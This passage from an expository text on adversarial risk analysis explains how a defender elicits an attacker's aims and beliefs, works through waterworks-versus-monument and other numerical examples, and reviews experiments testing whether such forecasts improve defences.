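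The firm forecasts each rival's price by simulating that rival's own pricing problem, then simulates the customer's choice among the offers. For the customer, it can draw random utilities, as a defender does for an attacker, or use a *discrete-choice model* with uncertain parameters, such as the logit rule. The basic version assumes that the rivals and the customer maximise expected utility, and García Rasines and colleagues refer to the 2016 paper for agents who don't.

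They also treat the rivals' prices as independent, which they think reasonable if there is no collusion. Banks and colleagues suggest a similar assumption to reduce computation, because the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for five attackers with four options each. If attackers may coordinate, assuming independence can change which target the defender should protect. Suppose two groups strike at once, each choosing the waterworks with probability 0.2 and the monument otherwise. If they choose independently, the defender expects to lose 67.9 if she protects the waterworks and 76.5 if she protects the monument, so she should protect the waterworks. If they always choose the same target, the expected losses are 60.5 and 55.7, so she should protect the monument.

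## Eliciting what the attacker values and believes

In the two-site problem, all the defender's forecasts depend on her belief that the waterworks is worth between 0 and 40 to the attacker and the monument is worth 100. Decision analysts call getting such numbers by questioning people *elicitation*, and they normally question the person who has to decide. The attacker won't answer, or will answer dishonestly, so the defender has to infer his honest answers from what other people know about him.

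### The order of the questions

The defender can go through the attacker's problem roughly as he would.

1. She lists his possible aims, such as publicity, economic damage, revenge or keeping his group together.
2. She lists what he could do, including nothing.
3. She builds a utility. A common form scores each action from 0 to 1 on every aim, multiplies each score by a weight for that aim, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. If V is the total, 1 − exp(−λV) describes an attacker who dislikes risk and exp(λV) one who likes it.
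4. She puts probability distributions on the weights and on λ, because she is unsure of them.
5. She assesses what he believes about his chance of success and his costs.
6. If he can't see the protection, she assesses what he expects it to be.

Splitting up the forecast lets different people answer the questions they know about, so nobody has to judge everything at once. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues (2021) describe this advantage in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*.

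| What the defender needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| His aims | Specialists on the group, working from its statements and record |
| His possible attacks | The same specialists, with security staff who know the weak points of the sites |
| How well each attack serves each aim | Engineers for physical damage, group specialists for publicity |
| His weights and attitude to risk | Group specialists, answering as he would |
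| His estimates of success and cost | Engineers for the real figures, intelligence analysts for how much of this he knows |
| His beliefs about the defence | Her own security staff, who know what an outsider can see |
| Her own losses | Only the defender |

The attacker's money, people and technical skill affect his chance of success, and intelligence experts generally consider them at least as important as his aims. In a 2013 dissertation on adaptive adversaries, Wang finds that a defender who is very unsure about these capabilities generally does not need a precise assessment of what the attacker wants.

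### Aims from words and conduct

Keeney's *Modeling Values for Anti-Terrorism Analysis* (2007) outlines how to build a *value model*, a list of objectives with numbers attached, for both a terrorist organisation and the Department of Homeland Security. Its worked example is the theft and misuse of plutonium. Keeney and von Winterfeldt's *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* (2010) identifies al-Qaeda's objectives from its own writings and spoken statements. It divides them into strategic, fundamental and means objectives and links them in a network that shows which objectives serve others.

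The network prevents double counting. Suppose a group wants publicity only because it brings in recruits. An analyst who gives publicity, recruits and damage a weight of one-third each has given two-thirds of the total to recruitment.

An attacker's behavior is also evidence of what it values. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007) sets out four hypotheses about how al-Qaeda's attacks might serve its ends. One is that it wants casualties that will frighten the United States into changing its policies, and another is that it wants to damage the American economy. A defender can treat each hypothesis as a different set of weights on the attacker's goals and revise the hypotheses' probabilities after each attack.

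Attacks reveal less about an attacker's aims than they seem to, because he also considers what is likely to work. In the two-site problem, if he passes over a protected monument and attacks the waterworks, the defender learns that he values the waterworks at more than 25. If he attacks the monument when neither site is protected, his choice shows only that he values the waterworks at less than 100, which she already knew.

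### Experts answering for the attacker

To estimate the weights, an analyst can ask someone who has studied the group to answer as the group would. John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, call this person an "adversary values expert". The expert lists the possible attacks, the outside events that could affect them and the group's objectives, and constructs a scale for each objective. The expert then answers questions about trade-offs, such as how much media coverage the group would give up for a given amount of extra damage, and about risk. Last, the expert scores every attack on every scale, giving a range where the consequences are uncertain.

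Some people who know a group well are uncomfortable giving numerical weights, and the weights they do give may have implications they haven't noticed. In Wang's example, an expert puts a heavy weight on population density without realising that Jersey City is denser than New York. Few experts would call Jersey City a leading terrorist target if asked directly.

Wang and Bier therefore ask experts only to rank targets, and then calculate which weights would produce that ranking. Suppose the attacker in the two-site problem has two aims, publicity and damage. The monument scores 1 for publicity and 0 for damage, and the waterworks scores 0 for publicity and 1 for damage. If *w* is the attacker's weight on damage, the waterworks is worth *w* to him and the monument is worth 1 − *w*. When the defender protects the monument, the attacker chooses the waterworks if 0.8*w* exceeds 0.2(1 − *w*), which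 is true when *w* is above 0.2.

To find out whether it is, she adds a hypothetical railway station that scores 0.8 on both aims, so it is worth 0.8 to him whatever *w* is. An expert who ranks the monument first, the station second and the waterworks last must think *w* is below 0.2. An expert who ranks the station first, the monument second and the waterworks last must think *w* is between 0.2 and 0.5.

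Suppose four experts give the first ranking and one gives the second. If the defender relies on them alone, she assigns a probability of 0.2 to *w* being above 0.2. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 12 = 41.6 if she protects the monument and 48 if she protects the waterworks, so she protects the monument.

*Bayesian density estimation*, one of two techniques that Wang and Bier use, lets her include her own prior opinion and give it the weight of some number of experts. Suppose she began by thinking every value of *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely, and gives this prior the weight of one expert. Her prior gives a probability of 0.8 that *w* is above 0.2, so the combined probability is (0.8 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.3. Her expected loss if she protects the monument rises to 56.4, so she should protect the waterworks. Her choice therefore depends on how much weight she gives to a prior that contained no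 information.

The other technique, *probabilistic inversion*, looks for the distribution of weights closest to a starting distribution that reproduces the share of experts who put each target at each rank. In the example, it also gives 0.2. The techniques differ when experts fall into camps. Wang invented a panel of five experts who each ranked ten of twenty US urban areas. Those who put Jersey City above Chicago, which suggests a heavy weight on population density, also tended to put Orange County above Newark. Bayesian density estimation kept the two camps as separate peaks in the distribution of the population density weight. Probabilistic inversion, which ignores who gave which ranks, put most of the probability between those peaks.

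In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*, Wang and Bier present their approach as a way to save training time and to keep experts' disagreements instead of pressing them to agree. Experts don't need to rank every target. In Wang's simulations, ranking about half of the targets usually gave weights moderately close to those from a full ranking, and the results were better when the attacker had few aims.

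In a real application, graduate students from countries where support for terrorism is relatively common ranked eight kinds of attack. For one student, Wang compared the utilities derived from his rankings with those from direct questions. Both methods gave the same three least attractive attacks, but nerve agent and anthrax had much higher utilities under the rankings. Wang suggests asking the student which answers he trusts more when such a gap appears.

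### Distributions around a best guess

Sometimes the defender has only a best guess, *m*, for one of the attacker's probabilities. She can spread a *beta distribution* around it, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. If she also judges the variance ν, she can calculate

α = *mk* and β = (1 − *m*)*k*, where *k* = *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ ν − 1.

Suppose her engineers put the chance of a successful attack on a protected site at 0.2, and she thinks the attacker has similar information. She takes 0.2 as the mean of his estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then *k* = 0.16 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 15, and his estimate has a Beta(3, 12) distribution. With *v* uniform on 0 to 40, this spread raises the probability that he switches from a protected monument to the waterworks from 0.375 to 0.40. That is a small difference, and an error in the mean would matter far more.

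Ríos Insua and colleagues also give a rule for revising the distribution. If *z* of *y* attempts succeed, the defender adds *z* to α and *y* − *z* to β, so three successes in five attempts would turn Beta(3, 12) into Beta(6, 14) and raise the mean from 0.2 to 0.3. The rule is convenient but imprecise, because it treats the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's opinion as uncertainty about the true success rate.

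The usual choice for several weights that must sum to 1 is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution to more than two shares. Suppose her best guesses for three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she gives the first a standard deviation of 0.1. The parameters must add up to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1² − 1 = 24, so they are 12, 7.2 and 4.8. That one standard deviation fixes the spread of all three weights, so she has fewer questions to answer, but she cannot express confidence about one aim and uncertainty about the others.

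### A small example in full

Ríos Insua and colleagues work through a case in which the defender either defends or does not, and the attacker sees this and either attacks or stays at home. For the attacker, a failed attack is the worst result, with utility 0, and a successful attack is the best, with utility 1. Staying at home has a utility *u* between the two, equal to the chance of success at which he would find attacking and staying at home equally good. He attacks when π, the chance of success he believes he has, is above *u*.

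The defender thinks the attacker probably doesn't much value staying at home, so she gives *u* a Beta(1, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 1/3 and makes low values the most likely. She thinks π is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 if she does not defend, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 if she does. She treats *u* and π as independent.

1. The Beta(1, 2) density is 2(1 − *u*). The probability that *u* is below a given π is the area under it from 0 to π, which is 2π − π².
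2. She averages this over the possible values of π. Adding up 2π − π² over a range means taking the change in π² − π³/3 from one end to the other, which she then divides by the width of the range.
3. Without a defence, π² − π³/3 is 0.6667 at π = 1 and 0.2083 at π = 0.5. The attack probability is (0.6667 − 0.2083) ÷ 0.5 = 0.917.
4. With a defence, it is 0.1387 at π = 0.4 and 0.0097 at π = 0.1. The attack probability is (0.1387 − 0.0097) ÷ 0.3 = 0.430.

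In a simulation with a million draws, Ríos Insua and colleagues estimate that the defence cuts the probability of an attack from 0.92 to 0.43. An analyst who compared only the means, 0.33 for *u* and 0.25 for π, would conclude that the defence is certain to deter the attacker.

In a longer example from the same chapter, a computer user can connect by a safe route that costs €150,000, a dangerous route, or the dangerous route with a security key that costs €50,000. The user is unsure of the criminal's costs, gains, appetite for risk and estimates of the damage, so draws them at random. On the dangerous route, the forecast probability of an attack is 0.66 without the key and 0.23 with it. The user's best choice is to take the dangerous route with the key.

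### Attackers who can't be asked and attackers who lie

John and Rosoff tested how well proxies do by studying two animal rights groups that used civil disobedience and were willing to talk. For each group, a research assistant built a utility model from published material alone, while a member of the group supplied answers separately.

For the first group, the proxy's and the insider's utilities had a correlation of 0.81, but this is weak evidence because only four campaigns were on both lists. The insider also thought of campaigns that the proxy had missed, and gave low scores to print advertising, which the proxy had rated highly. For the second group, the correlation was 0.58 across seven campaigns, although both sources picked the same favourite.

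Both insiders gave media attention much more weight than the proxies did, 41% compared with 18% at the first group. John and Rosoff think that groups don't advertise this aim, and they advise analysts to look for hidden or understated objectives. Interviews can also miss objectives, since earlier research found that people asked about their own decisions may leave out almost half of those that matter to them. A terrorist group is likely to hide more than these groups did, so a defender's proxies will probably be less accurate than these were.

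Some attackers also mislead on purpose. Jessee, in *Tactical Means, Strategic Ends*, describes al-Qaeda's use of denial and deception to achieve strategic results. A defender can allow for this by asking how likely the attacker would be to make a statement if it were false. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.375 probability that he would switch to the waterworks if she protected a monument, and he then announces that he would never attack a water supply. If an attacker with no interest in the waterworks would say this with probability 0.9, and an interested one with probability 0.6, Bayes' rule lowers her forecast only to 0.29, and she should still protect the waterworks. The statement should change her decision only if she thinks an interested attacker would make it with probability below about 0.48.

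Those probabilities are hard to judge, and a clever attacker will choose statements that she is likely to believe. Comparing sources helps somewhat. Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John (2016) drew up one list of objectives from interviews and presentations by 59 experts and another from leaders' speeches and internet sources, and found the lists similar (*Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State*). But experts read the speeches too, so misleading speeches could make both lists wrong in the same way.

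### Attackers who don't think like the defender

The easiest mistake is to assume that the attacker's gains equal the defender's losses. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, gives the example of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people but caused widespread panic and cost about a billion dollars. A model that measured success in deaths would have given that attack a low score.

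They recommend adding aims that have little to do with politics to the list. Citing the political scientist Max Abrahms, they argue that terrorist groups often act to ensure their own survival, for example by rejecting settlements that offer real concessions. One study they cite found that members were ten times more likely to have joined for social bonds than for ideology. This is a good reason to include the group's survival as an aim, but members' reasons for joining are only indirect evidence of how their leaders choose targets.

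Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller also suggest adjusting the attacker's probabilities for his state of mind. In laboratory research, anger makes people more optimistic and readier to take risks, and fear does the opposite. In the small example, if anger adds 0.1 to the chance of success he sees against a defended target, the forecast rises from 0.43 to 0.57. If fear subtracts 0.1, the forecast falls to 0.27. They think anger is more likely while a group plans an attack and fear more likely in those who carry it out. They admit that analysts may struggle to tell which emotion is at work, and they found no direct evidence of how accurately terrorists judge their chances. A defender could reasonably use such research to widen her distributions, but has less reason to shift them in one direction.

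An attacker's priorities may also change after an event or a change of leader, so even a careful elicitation may become outdated. *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents* offers a framework for inferring such changes, whereas earlier work treated preferences as fixed.

### Costs and benefits that move together

If the defender assesses the attacker's cost *c* and benefit *b* separately, she has to decide how they are related. An attacker who cares only about average profit attacks when πb exceeds *c*, or equivalently when π exceeds *c*/*b*. Ríos Insua and colleagues draw *c* and *b* independently for simplicity, but warn that costlier attacks usually bring larger benefits.

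Suppose an attack is equally likely to be simple, with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 50, or elaborate, with a cost of 40 and a benefit of 200. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.2 in both cases, so an attacker who thinks his chance of success is 0.15 never attacks. If the analyst draws the cost and the benefit independently, a quarter of the draws combine a cost of 10 with a benefit of 200, a ratio of 0.05. The forecast then assigns a probability of 0.25 to an attack he would never make.

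The defender can draw *b* and *c* together or ask for the ratio *c*/*b* directly. The small example asks for the ratio, because it equals *u* for such an attacker. This doesn't remove the problem completely, since an attacker who spends more probably expects a better chance of success. If the attackers with the highest *u* were always the most confident, the forecasts would be 1 and 0.38 instead of 0.92 and 0.43.

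### Divided groups

An attacker is often a group whose members want different things. Siebert and colleagues listed the objectives of the Islamic State's leaders and followers separately. The leaders wanted to establish, govern and expand a caliphate, while the followers sought humanitarian, religious and personal fulfilment. The two sets of objectives were closely aligned, so treating that group as one decision-maker may do little harm.

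If factions within a group disagree, the defender should forecast the attack for each faction and combine the forecasts using her judgement of how likely each faction is to prevail. Averaging the factions' weights can mislead her. Suppose that one faction puts a weight of 0.05 on damage and another puts 0.3 on it. An attacker with the average weight, 0.175, would strike the monument whether or not she protects it. But if each faction is equally likely to get its way, the probability that the group strikes the waterworks instead is 0.5.

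Disagreement among experts about a united group can produce the same two-peaked distribution as a divided group. The forecast for the first attack is the same in both cases, but the forecasts for the next one differ. If the group is united, the first attack shows which experts were right, but if it is divided, the other faction may choose next time.

Analysts sometimes merge attackers for convenience. In *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity*, Couce Vieira, Houmb and Rios Insua (2014) use one generic criminal, driven mostly by money, to represent every organisation that might attack an offshore rig. They note that a foreign power or a rival company could hire such criminals for sabotage. Those criminals would then have their employer's aims as well as their own.

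### Aims and attacks that nobody listed

To allow for aims the defender has missed, Wang adds an unnamed aim to the attacker's utility. Its score for each target is unknown, and the calculation estimates its weight along with the others. The weight rose when the invented experts ranked Las Vegas among the top ten targets despite its low expected property losses and population density. The scores can also suggest what the aim is. One panel's scores were high for Los Angeles and low for Seattle and Jersey City, so Wang proposed that the aim involved the entertainment industry.

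With the unnamed aim included, every target on the list has some probability of attack, however much the defender spends to protect it, so an unexpected choice is less improbable under the model. But the same rankings can have other explanations. Wang shows that a negative weight on population density, which represents an attacker who wants to avoid killing many people, also accounts for Las Vegas and would predict different targets elsewhere. The unnamed aim also gets some weight even when the named aims explain a ranking perfectly, and that weight becomes negligible only with about 15 or more targets.

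Allowing for an attacker aim she can't name doesn't help the defender if a target or method is missing from her list. She could give "some other attack" a probability, but she couldn't estimate the loss from it or compare protections against it. She can ask people with different backgrounds to add to the list and favour protections that are useful against many attacks, such as emergency services, but she still wouldn't know how much she had missed.

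### What he believes about the defence

An attacker's speeches and past targets show his aims, but his beliefs about the defence depend on what he has recently seen or heard, and he has good reason to hide them. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which applies ARA to automatic filters that an opponent tries to fool, calls his utility "relatively easy to model" because it consists mainly of his gains, his costs and his liking for risk. The probability he assigns to getting past the filter is harder to model because it requires a further level of nested beliefs.

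Many models avoid the question by assuming that the attacker knows everything that matters. Banks and colleagues make this assumption in the 2026 convoy model. They leave to later work the case in which the insurgent, like the commander, has to learn the gains and losses.

A defender can start from what the attacker could have found out about her defences, such as barriers visible from the street, published budgets and what former staff know. *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk* describes terrorists of many ideologies continuously weighing security and risk, so she should expect a serious attacker to have looked for this information. She can then give the same material to people who don't know her plans and ask what they think she has protected. If seven out of ten say the monument, a distribution centred on 0.7 is a reasonable model of the probability the attacker assigns to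 the monument being protected.

That is well below the 0.94 at which her best choice changes, so she should protect the monument. But she can't learn from the panel whether he has an informant on her staff.

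## Testing whether the forecasts are any good

Eliciting an attacker's aims, beliefs and chances of success takes far more work than asking an expert how likely an attack is. The extra work is worth doing only if it leads to better forecasts, or at least to better protections, and there is little evidence on either point.

### A simulation that measured its own noise

Ríos Insua and colleagues used a simulation to argue for splitting up the forecast, based on their small example with one possible defence and one possible attack. To represent experts who state the attack probabilities directly, they treated every pair of probabilities, one with the defence and one without, as equally likely, as long as the defence did not make an attack more likely. Each probability then has a variance of 1/18, or about 0.056.

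For ARA, they drew *u*, the attacker's utility for staying at home, uniformly from 0 to 1, and spread his two chances of success in the same way as the direct forecasts. They computed the forecast 10,000 times, using 10,000 random draws each time. Without a defence, the forecast had a variance of 2.24 × 10⁻⁵. They concluded that ARA tends to give more precise estimates.

The two variances measure different things, as working out the ARA forecast exactly makes clear.

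1. The attacker attacks when π, the chance of success he believes he has, is above *u*. Because *u* is uniform from 0 to 1, the probability that it is below a given π is π itself.
2. The forecast is therefore the average of π, which is 2/3 without a defence.
3. Each run estimates this by counting attacks in 10,000 draws. A proportion *p* estimated from *n* draws has variance p(1 − p)/n, which here is (2/3 × 1/3) ÷ 10,000 = 2.22 × 10⁻⁵.

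The chapter's other figures fit the same formula. Under its second set of assumptions, the exact forecasts are 0.830 without a defence and 0.377 with one, so the variances should be 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.35 × 10⁻⁵. The chapter reports 1.42 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.35 × 10⁻⁵.

The variance of 0.056 measures how widely experts' opinions might differ, while the variance of 2.24 × 10⁻⁵ measures how much ARA's simulated estimate varies around one fixed answer from run to run. With a million draws per run, the second variance would have been a hundred times smaller, but the defender would have learned nothing more about the attacker, just as an expert who always answered 2/3 would have had a variance of zero.

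A fair comparison would let the experts disagree about π as well as in their direct forecasts. The ARA forecast in this example equals the expert's average for π, so if those averages were as scattered as the direct forecasts, the ARA forecasts would be too. Splitting the question up could still help if people judge the parts better than the whole, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

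### Three decisions in the news

The chapter promised such experiments, and two of its authors took part in the first. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, brought 96 people into a laboratory in Spain in April 2019. They asked whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. For each question, a participant gave four answers in steps of ten percentage points:

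1. the probability that the person would act;
2. the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, which is *u*;
3. the person's actual chance of success, π;
4. the probability that the person would act, again.

Participants earned more if their forecasts turned out well. Gomez and colleagues then used four rules to combine the second and third answers into a forecast. The last column shows each rule's forecast for a participant who thinks May has a 0.4 chance of winning but would want a 0.6 chance.

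| Rule | Forecast that the person acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximisation | 1 if π is above *u*, 0 if it is below | 0 |
| ARA | Probability that π is above *u*, allowing for normal errors in the participant's judgements | 0.16 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 |
| Logit | exp(π) ÷ (exp(π) + exp(u)) | 0.45 |
| Proportional | π ÷ (π + u) | 0.40 |

They assumed smaller errors for participants who said they knew the subject well, instead of asking participants how large their errors might be.

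Participants' direct forecasts were often inconsistent with their own reasoning. In 30% of the 288 cases, a participant gave a probability above one-half to an action that their other answers made unattractive, or the reverse, and about 64% of participants did this at least once. Most people kept their first forecast when asked again, but those who changed it improved.

Gomez and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, (f − o)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. Exact maximisation scored worse than the direct forecasts because its forecasts were so extreme. The other three rules scored better than the direct forecasts, but none was clearly best.

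This is the most direct evidence that decomposition helps, but it is weak. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25. The best score, 0.194, came from averaging the forecasts of participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions. None of the three events happened, so giving each a probability of 0.44 would have matched that score, and giving each a probability of 0 would have scored perfectly. Three outcomes, all of them "no", are very little evidence about which method forecasts best, though 96 participants are plenty for studying how people differ.

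The improvement may also come mostly from the logit rule pulling forecasts towards the middle, rather than from thinking about the other person's decision. With utilities between 0 and 1, the rule can only give forecasts from 0.27 to 0.73. Suppose half of a group gives a probability of 0.9 to something that doesn't happen and the other half gives 0.1. Their average score is 0.41. If an analyst moves every forecast halfway to 0.5, the average improves to 0.29, even though nobody has learned anything. Gomez and colleagues found that combining the answers helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best, which is what such a pull would do. Comparing the combined forecasts with direct forecasts moved the same distance towards 0.5 would settle this, and the published data and code should make that possible.

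The experiment also did not involve a defence. The main reason to use ARA is that the attack forecast changes with the protection. Nobody has yet tested whether decomposition helps people predict that change.

### Checking the parts

A forecast built from parts can be no better than those parts, and the experimenters did not have Theresa May's own account of what chance of winning she would have wanted. The correlations of 0.81 and 0.58 that John and Rosoff found between proxies' and insiders' utilities come from only four and seven campaigns, respectively. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.7 to nearly 1 for the first and from −0.3 to 0.9 for the second. Both include zero, so these results don't rule out that the proxies were no use.

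The second comparison was also an easier test than it looks, because the insider accepted the proxy's list of campaigns, its objectives and its scores for every campaign, and supplied only weights and attitudes to risk. Even so, the insider and the proxy agreed on little beyond the favourite, a campaign against Antarctic whaling. Both insiders insisted that media attention was an end in itself, whereas an analyst might reasonably have treated it as a means and given it no weight of its own.

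Imagining oneself in the other side's position seems to improve forecasts very little. *Role Thinking* reports an experiment in which 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 students of organisational behaviour read about nine real conflicts, thought about how each party would see the situation, and predicted what the parties had decided. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students instead played the people involved and argued the matter out, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. In a related test, 21 game theorists were right on 28% of the decisions, no better than guessing, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton.

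These results aren't direct evidence against ARA, which has the defender estimate particular numbers rather than imagine in general how the attacker thinks. But they suggest that a defender who has to guess what an attacker expects her to do should have people play both sides, and should be suspicious of an expert who is merely confident that he sees things as the attacker would. Gomez and colleagues list role-playing among the methods their own still needs to be tested against.

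### People playing the attacker

Computer scientists have run much larger tests by paying people to play attackers in simple games. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, used a game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players choose which of eight targets to attack after seeing the reward for hitting each one, the penalty for being caught there and the probability that one of three guards is present. The tests included 547 people and 11,102 games.

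The researchers compared two forecasts of these choices. One was the logit rule applied to expected value. The other applied the same rule to a cruder score,

−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty),

whose weights they had estimated from 33 earlier players. Penalties are negative numbers. By this score, an extra ten percentage points of protection puts a player off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. In 100 sets of payoffs that the researchers had kept aside, the cruder score gave forecasts compatible with the players' choices in 51, and expected value in only 8. Adding the defender's own payoffs to the score gave 44. People seem to have weighed up the features of a target without multiplying probabilities by rewards.

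Nguyen and colleagues then designed defences from the better forecast and tried them on new players. The rival method doesn't predict what the attacker will do, but limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from his best choice, in proportion to how much the attacker himself loses by doing so. They compared the two methods on 22 sets of payoffs, choosing ones for which the methods recommended different defences.

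| Players | Targets | Forecast-based defence clearly better | No clear difference | Rival clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Israeli intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, weights from the 8-target game | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, weights estimated again | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

When the researchers gave the rival the same score and tuned it, the first result shrank to 5 against 3. A defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse against the 27 experts than the forecast-based one in all 22 cases, even though the experts played more rationally than the online workers.

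For ARA, this is good evidence that modelling how attackers choose improves defence, and that assuming they maximise exactly can make it worse. The experiments did not test the harder part, which is guessing the players' rewards and penalties as a real defender would have to. The experimenters set these, so the defender knew them exactly.

### Accurate forecasts and good defences

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better defence. In the waterworks and monument example, when the attacker can see which site the defender has protected, the true probability that he switches to the waterworks if she protects the monument is 0.375. She should protect the waterworks whenever that probability is above 0.243. A forecast of 0.60 is off by 0.225 but still leads her to protect the waterworks, while a forecast of 0.20 is off by only 0.175 but leads her to protect the monument, which raises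 her expected loss from 48 to 67.5.

In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models that predict players best also produce the best defences. They tended to in games like the airport one, but the connection was extremely weak in games where the attacker picks a route through a network. It was stronger when the models had learned from defences that left the attackers more choice. A defender who has always protected the same sites in the same way therefore has poor data for forecasting, even if the record is long.

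In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) trained a model of attackers directly on how well the resulting defence would do, rather than fitting it to predict attacks and then choosing a defence. On the 2013 players' choices, its forecasts were 2–20% worse by a standard measure of error, yet the defences were better in most settings. The advantage reached 33% with 8 targets, and 66% with 24 targets when the model had only one attack per game to learn from. Its errors were smaller on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger on those that mattered little. The researchers calculated these results from a model fitted to the old choices, and no new players faced the defences.

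A good forecast may also fail to help the person who receives it. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had 80 online workers defend a six-part computer network for 40 rounds against a program that learned as it attacked. Half saw only the payoffs and results, and the other half also saw probabilities derived from a model of the attacker. The second group did not reliably protect more data than the first. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped moving at random, the second group was ahead by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

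The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Each round exposed at most one part of the network, so all the scores were close to the top of the scale, and 40 people per group were enough to detect only a fairly large effect. Players also had to turn the displayed probabilities into a choice, whereas ARA calculates the choice. The result is therefore more a warning about showing forecasts to busy staff than about the method.

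### Routing against a simulated opponent

*Adversarial Graph Traversal*, the 2026 convoy model, is a test of ARA's own machinery with no human players. Banks and colleagues generated 100 sets of gains and costs on a grid of 36 junctions and sent a simulated commander across each one under every combination of four factors:

- the opponent: none, level 0 or level 1;
- whether she allows for an opponent;
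- her expectations: accurate, 10% too high or 10% too low;
- how far ahead she searches: one step, three steps, or a distance that depends on how much she has just learned.

That makes 54 combinations and 5,400 trips. She collected about 70 points on average without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Modeling an opponent raised her score by about 5 points when he was there and lowered it by nearly as much when he wasn't, so on these figures she should model one if she thinks there is at least an even chance that he exists.

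A gain of 5 is useful but small compared with the damage the opponent does. His presence or absence explains about 66% of all the variation in her results, while whether she correctly accounted for it explains less than 1%. Chance differences between trips had a standard deviation of about 11. On the single trip described earlier, she gained 11.6 by allowing for the opponent, more than twice the average benefit. Errors of 10% in her expectations made almost no difference when she faced an opponent.

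The simulation also favored her, because the opponent was always one of the two types in her model and cut gains by exactly the 30% she assumed. The study therefore shows what she gains by reasoning well from a correct list of possible opponents. An opponent who chose junctions at random, or by a rule she had not considered, might have reduced her 5-point gain or turned it into a loss.

### How a defender could keep score

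Nobody seems to have scored ARA forecasts against real attacks. Zhuang and Bier write in their abstract in *Introductions to Adversary Behavior* that few if any models of intelligent adversaries have been validated, because there are so few data. Slides on the website of ALERT, an American research centre, mention a 2013 conference on the problem and say that validation is sometimes not feasible for rare events.

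Suppose the true probability of an attack is 0.375 in each of many similar cases. One forecaster always says 0.375 and another always says 0.2. The first has the better expected Brier score by (0.375 − 0.2)² = 0.031, but the difference between their scores in a single case has a standard deviation of 0.17. The defender would need about 120 cases before the expected advantage was twice its standard error, and a port that fears one attack in a generation will never collect that many.

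A defender can test her forecasts against real attacks where attacks are common. Rangers find the snares that poachers leave, and *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) tested its models on records from a national park in Uganda. Companies that face constant attempts to break into their computers also have many attacks to test against. Such a defender could score her forecasts as follows.

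1. Before each period begins, she writes down the protection in place, the probability of each attack and the date on which she will check.
2. She records rival forecasts beside it: a direct one from the same experts, one based only on past frequencies, and the direct one moved towards 0.5.
3. At the end she scores all of them, counting attempts that failed as well as those that succeeded.
4. She also works out which protection each forecast would have recommended, since a forecast that is further off may still recommend the better one.

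The record would cover only the protections the defender actually used, so she could not use it to test her forecasts for the others, although her choice depended on those too. If she has many similar sites, she can vary the protection among them, preferably at random, and see whether attacks shift as she predicted.

A defender who has seen few attacks can test her forecasting method on other people's cases. Ríos Insua and colleagues note that nearly 30% of the questions in one large forecasting study involved adversaries, such as whether Syria would use chemical or biological weapons by a given date. Asking forecasters to answer a few hundred such questions, both directly and by breaking them into parts, would repeat the Spanish experiment with enough outcomes to be informative. She can also check some of the parts herself. Staff can test her engineers' estimates of how likely an attack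 is to succeed by trying to break in, and former members of a group can say how it ranked its targets, although their answers may be out of date.

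## Solving larger problems and checking that the answer is stable

A defender with two sites can solve her problem on paper, but a company with dozens of possible sets of controls that also worries about fires and computer viruses needs a way to keep track of what depends on what, and a computer to do the averaging.

### Putting both sides in one diagram

An *influence diagram* is a graph of one person's decision problem. Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain events and hexagons for utilities. An arrow into an oval or a hexagon means that its value depends on what the arrow comes from, and an arrow into a rectangle means that the person has that information when deciding. A *bi-agent influence diagram* combines the defender's and the attacker's problems in one graph, with a colour for each side and stripes for events that matter to both. The analyst then separates it into one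 diagram for each side.

1. For the defender's version, she turns the attacker's decision into an oval and removes whatever concerns only him, such as his risk of being caught.
2. For the attacker's version, she removes whatever concerns only the defender. The defender's decision becomes a known fact if he sees it and an oval if he doesn't.
3. She starts with the last decision in time. If it is the attacker's, she forecasts it by simulation. If it is the defender's, she finds the best option in each situation.
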